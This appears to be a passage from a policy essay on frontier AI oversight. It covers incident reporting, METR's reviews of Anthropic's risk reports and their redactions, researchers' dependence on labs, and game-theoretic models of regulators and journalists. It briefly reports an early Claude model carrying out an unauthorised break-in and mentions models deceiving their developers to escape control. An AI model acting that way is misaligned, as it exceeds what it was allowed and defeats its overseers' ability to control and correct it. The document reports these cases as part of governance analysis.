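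A company may not know what its own systems have done, so slow disclosure does not prove that it hid something. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not discover until August. It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three similar incidents. It found the fourth only after gathering more transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A duty to monitor might have led Anthropic to find the break-in sooner, but a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have applied until August.

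What companies must report also depends on how the law defines an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an earlier federal draft with laws in California and New York. The federal draft would have counted some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, which the state laws would not, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A company could therefore comply fully with either approach without reporting some incidents that the other was meant to cover.

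### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR reviewed the internal version of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because its safeguards or training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

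Anthropic left some examples out of the public report, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have thought too highly of the safeguards, even if every statement in it was true. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the review before publication.

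A second assessment, in November, covered a more sensitive subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had extensive access to private data on this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

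That reason is plausible, and publishing such methods could speed up the race. But outsiders can't check whether a redaction protects the public or the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of 2, but in the private version it said that it had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also wrote that the models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

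METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This gives a lab some reason to redact less, since readers may suspect that the missing material is damaging. A government inspector with a legal right to the full evidence could do more, by acting on it without publishing anything that rivals could use.

Evaluators also inform governments about AI labs. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), the president of METR, told a subcommittee about an OpenAI incident and wider patterns of risk across the industry. METR could speak about several labs because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part in its pilot assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When all the main labs take part, no lab has to disclose information while its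 rivals keep theirs secret. But any lab can withdraw, which is why Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law requiring every company to admit independent monitors.

### Universities and a shared source of facts

Two labs or governments can fail to cooperate because they disagree about the danger, as the two countries in the RAND example did. The International AI Safety Report is meant to give them common facts. Governments asked for it after the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It summarises evidence on what AI can do, the risks and ways of managing them, but it doesn't recommend policies.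 That makes it easier for rivals to accept, since agreeing that models sometimes behave differently when tested doesn't commit a government to stop building them.

The report can't settle every disagreement between governments. Its first edition described an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean adopting an unnecessary or useless rule, while waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. Two governments that accept the same evidence may still choose differently because one fears bad rules more than the other does. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, though it had supported the first. The report also relies mainly on public evidence, and METR's redactions show that some of the best evidence is inside the labs.

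University researchers who want to produce their own evidence depend on the labs in three ways:

- **Models.** Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that labs' terms of use can expose independent researchers to account suspensions or legal action. They ask labs to promise not to punish good-faith safety research.
- **Money.** Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, studied computer science departments at four leading universities. Among AI researchers whose funding they could trace, most had received money from large technology companies.
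- **Computing power.** Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies had produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, so universities mostly study systems that others built.

A researcher can accept a lab's money and still criticise it. But a lab can choose whom to fund and whom to give early access, so friendly researchers may get more money and earlier access even if nobody changes a result. Public computing centres and a legal right to test models would make researchers less dependent on labs. They would also help the labs' future staff train outside the labs.

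### A shared gain that mathematicians and labs fought over

Competition for credit has made cooperation harder in mathematics, even though a published proof is a public good and AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026. Only one person or team can be the first to prove a theorem, and mathematicians' careers depend partly on being first.

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because they regard a solution as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A lab can use a famous solution to show customers and investors that its model is ahead, even if hardly anyone understands the argument.

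The dispute is also about who gets the credit. *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) describes three rules: the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians signed, reserves credit for humans; OpenAI signs papers as a company; and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. In October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's complaint that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

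The division of the gain matters as well as its size, as with the prize in an AI race. Suppose a mathematician expects a gain of 5 from working alone for several years, and a project with a lab would produce 20 in total. If the lab takes 17 in publicity, the mathematician gets 3 and should refuse. If the total doubled to 40 and the shares stayed the same, the mathematician would get 6 and should accept. But if the lab took all of the increase, the mathematician would still get 3. The lab might also solve the problem without help, in which case refusing would be worth much less than 5 and the mathematician might accept 3 and resent it.

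Mathematicians can withhold their help from labs, which want experts to confirm that a result matters and to explain it, even when a computer has checked the proof. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, which means many mathematicians were using the technology while they argued about the rules. They could make their help conditional on full credit for earlier work and a readable explanation of each result. These terms would burden a lab much less than delaying a model's release, which makes this dispute easier to settle than one over the pace of AI development.

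### When regulators, users and journalists are players too

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators and users as players alongside developers, whereas most models treat the regulator as a fixed part of the rules. Developers choose whether to build safe AI, users choose whether to trust it, and regulators choose whether to do their job properly, which takes resources. Strategies spread by imitation, as in the simulated AI race. The paper finds that safe development requires regulators to have an incentive to regulate effectively.

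In a simplified example, a developer earns 10 if users adopt its AI. Making the AI safe costs the developer 3, and an effective regulator fines an unsafe developer 5. The regulator gains 4 in funding and standing when people use AI, but regulating effectively costs it 2.

| Users adopt AI | Regulator's best choice | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the regulator does | Do nothing (4 against 2) | Unsafe (10 against 7) |
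| Only if the regulator is effective | Regulate (2 against 0) | Safe (7 against 5) |

If users trust AI however it is regulated, the regulator can relax, and the developer then cuts safety. If they trust only well-regulated AI, the regulator has to earn their trust. This fails if effective regulation costs the regulator more than its payoff of 4. Alalawi and colleagues likewise find that such users can bring about safe AI if regulation is not too expensive. Governments can instead reward regulators who do well, which produces some safe development if the AI is not too risky for users. However, if the reward is for catching offenders, it disappears once developers comply, and regulators may then stop making the effort.

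Users usually can't tell a good regulator from a bad one, or safe AI from unsafe AI. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes journalists and other commentators in its model, who can investigate developers or regulators. They can act as "soft" regulation where official regulation is missing, but only if good investigation costs little enough or is rewarding enough.

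Suppose there is no regulator, and a share *q* of users reject unsafe AI because they follow commentators who really investigate it. With the numbers above, an unsafe developer earns 10(1 − *q*) and a safe one earns 7, so safety is more profitable when *q* is above 30%. If safety costs 6 instead of 3, *q* has to be above 60%. If the market becomes ten times as valuable while safety still costs 3, *q* only has to be above 3%. Higher stakes help in this case because unsafe developers lose more revenue when users reject them, while safety costs the same.

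Investigation is itself a public good, though, because one newspaper pays for it and its competitors can repeat the findings the next day. Users also protect themselves better than they protect others. A company may buy a model that writes excellent software even if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the same roles of developers, regulators and users. The models trusted less and defected more than the theory predicted, and making users' trust conditional sometimes reduced cooperation. Results varied with the model used. Distrustful users can leave developers with too few customers to reward safety, so regulators need to be able to win back lost trust.

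### Getting too close

An outsider needs to be close to a lab to know what it is doing, but closeness can also discourage criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the job, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. These ties make METR less suitable as the only check, but they do not show that its findings are wrong, and it has severely criticised Anthropic's risk report.

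Auditors can also become dependent on the labs that pay them. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, supported the July FRONTIER Act and, in a quote published by Capitol Releases, favoured "a competitive market of independent verifiers". If labs choose and pay their verifiers, verifiers may compete by being lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors hired by the factories often falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The White House has set a December deadline for labs to hire auditors. The government could follow the Gujarat design by assigning those auditors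 and having a common fund pay them.

Campaign groups can become dependent too. In November 2026, critics of Anthropic published the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who signed it, said that many safety groups privately agreed but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. He did not name them, so his claim is hard to check. Employees face the more direct risk of being fired. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI fired three people in October, one of whom believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

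A company that helps write the law can influence every later check on it. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. After the leak, Anthropic had to defend the draft against people who had expected more from a company that asks for regulation, much as happens in the models with journalists.

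Lawmakers still need the labs' knowledge to write workable rules. They can ask for it in public hearings, where rivals and critics can respond, and publish the drafts companies send them. A law that leaves the details to CAISI also needs to protect CAISI's staff from pressure from labs that might later employ them.

Labs and governments can also make agreements that harm people outside them. Suppose releasing a model early is worth 10 to a lab and 5 to its government in taxes and military advantage, but causes expected damage of 20 to everyone else. Together, the lab and the government gain 15 from the release, while the world as a whole loses 5. Adding a second lab to the talks would not change this if that lab also gained from early release. Better cooperation between the participants could make such an agreement easier to reach.

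Developers' incentives would change if the people harmed by their models had a legal claim against them. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, though people abroad might struggle to use an American law. They would also need to know what had happened. If a developer had to notify the affected people directly, as well as its own government, they could seek compensation and protect themselves without waiting for the developer or the government to decide that disclosure was in its interest.
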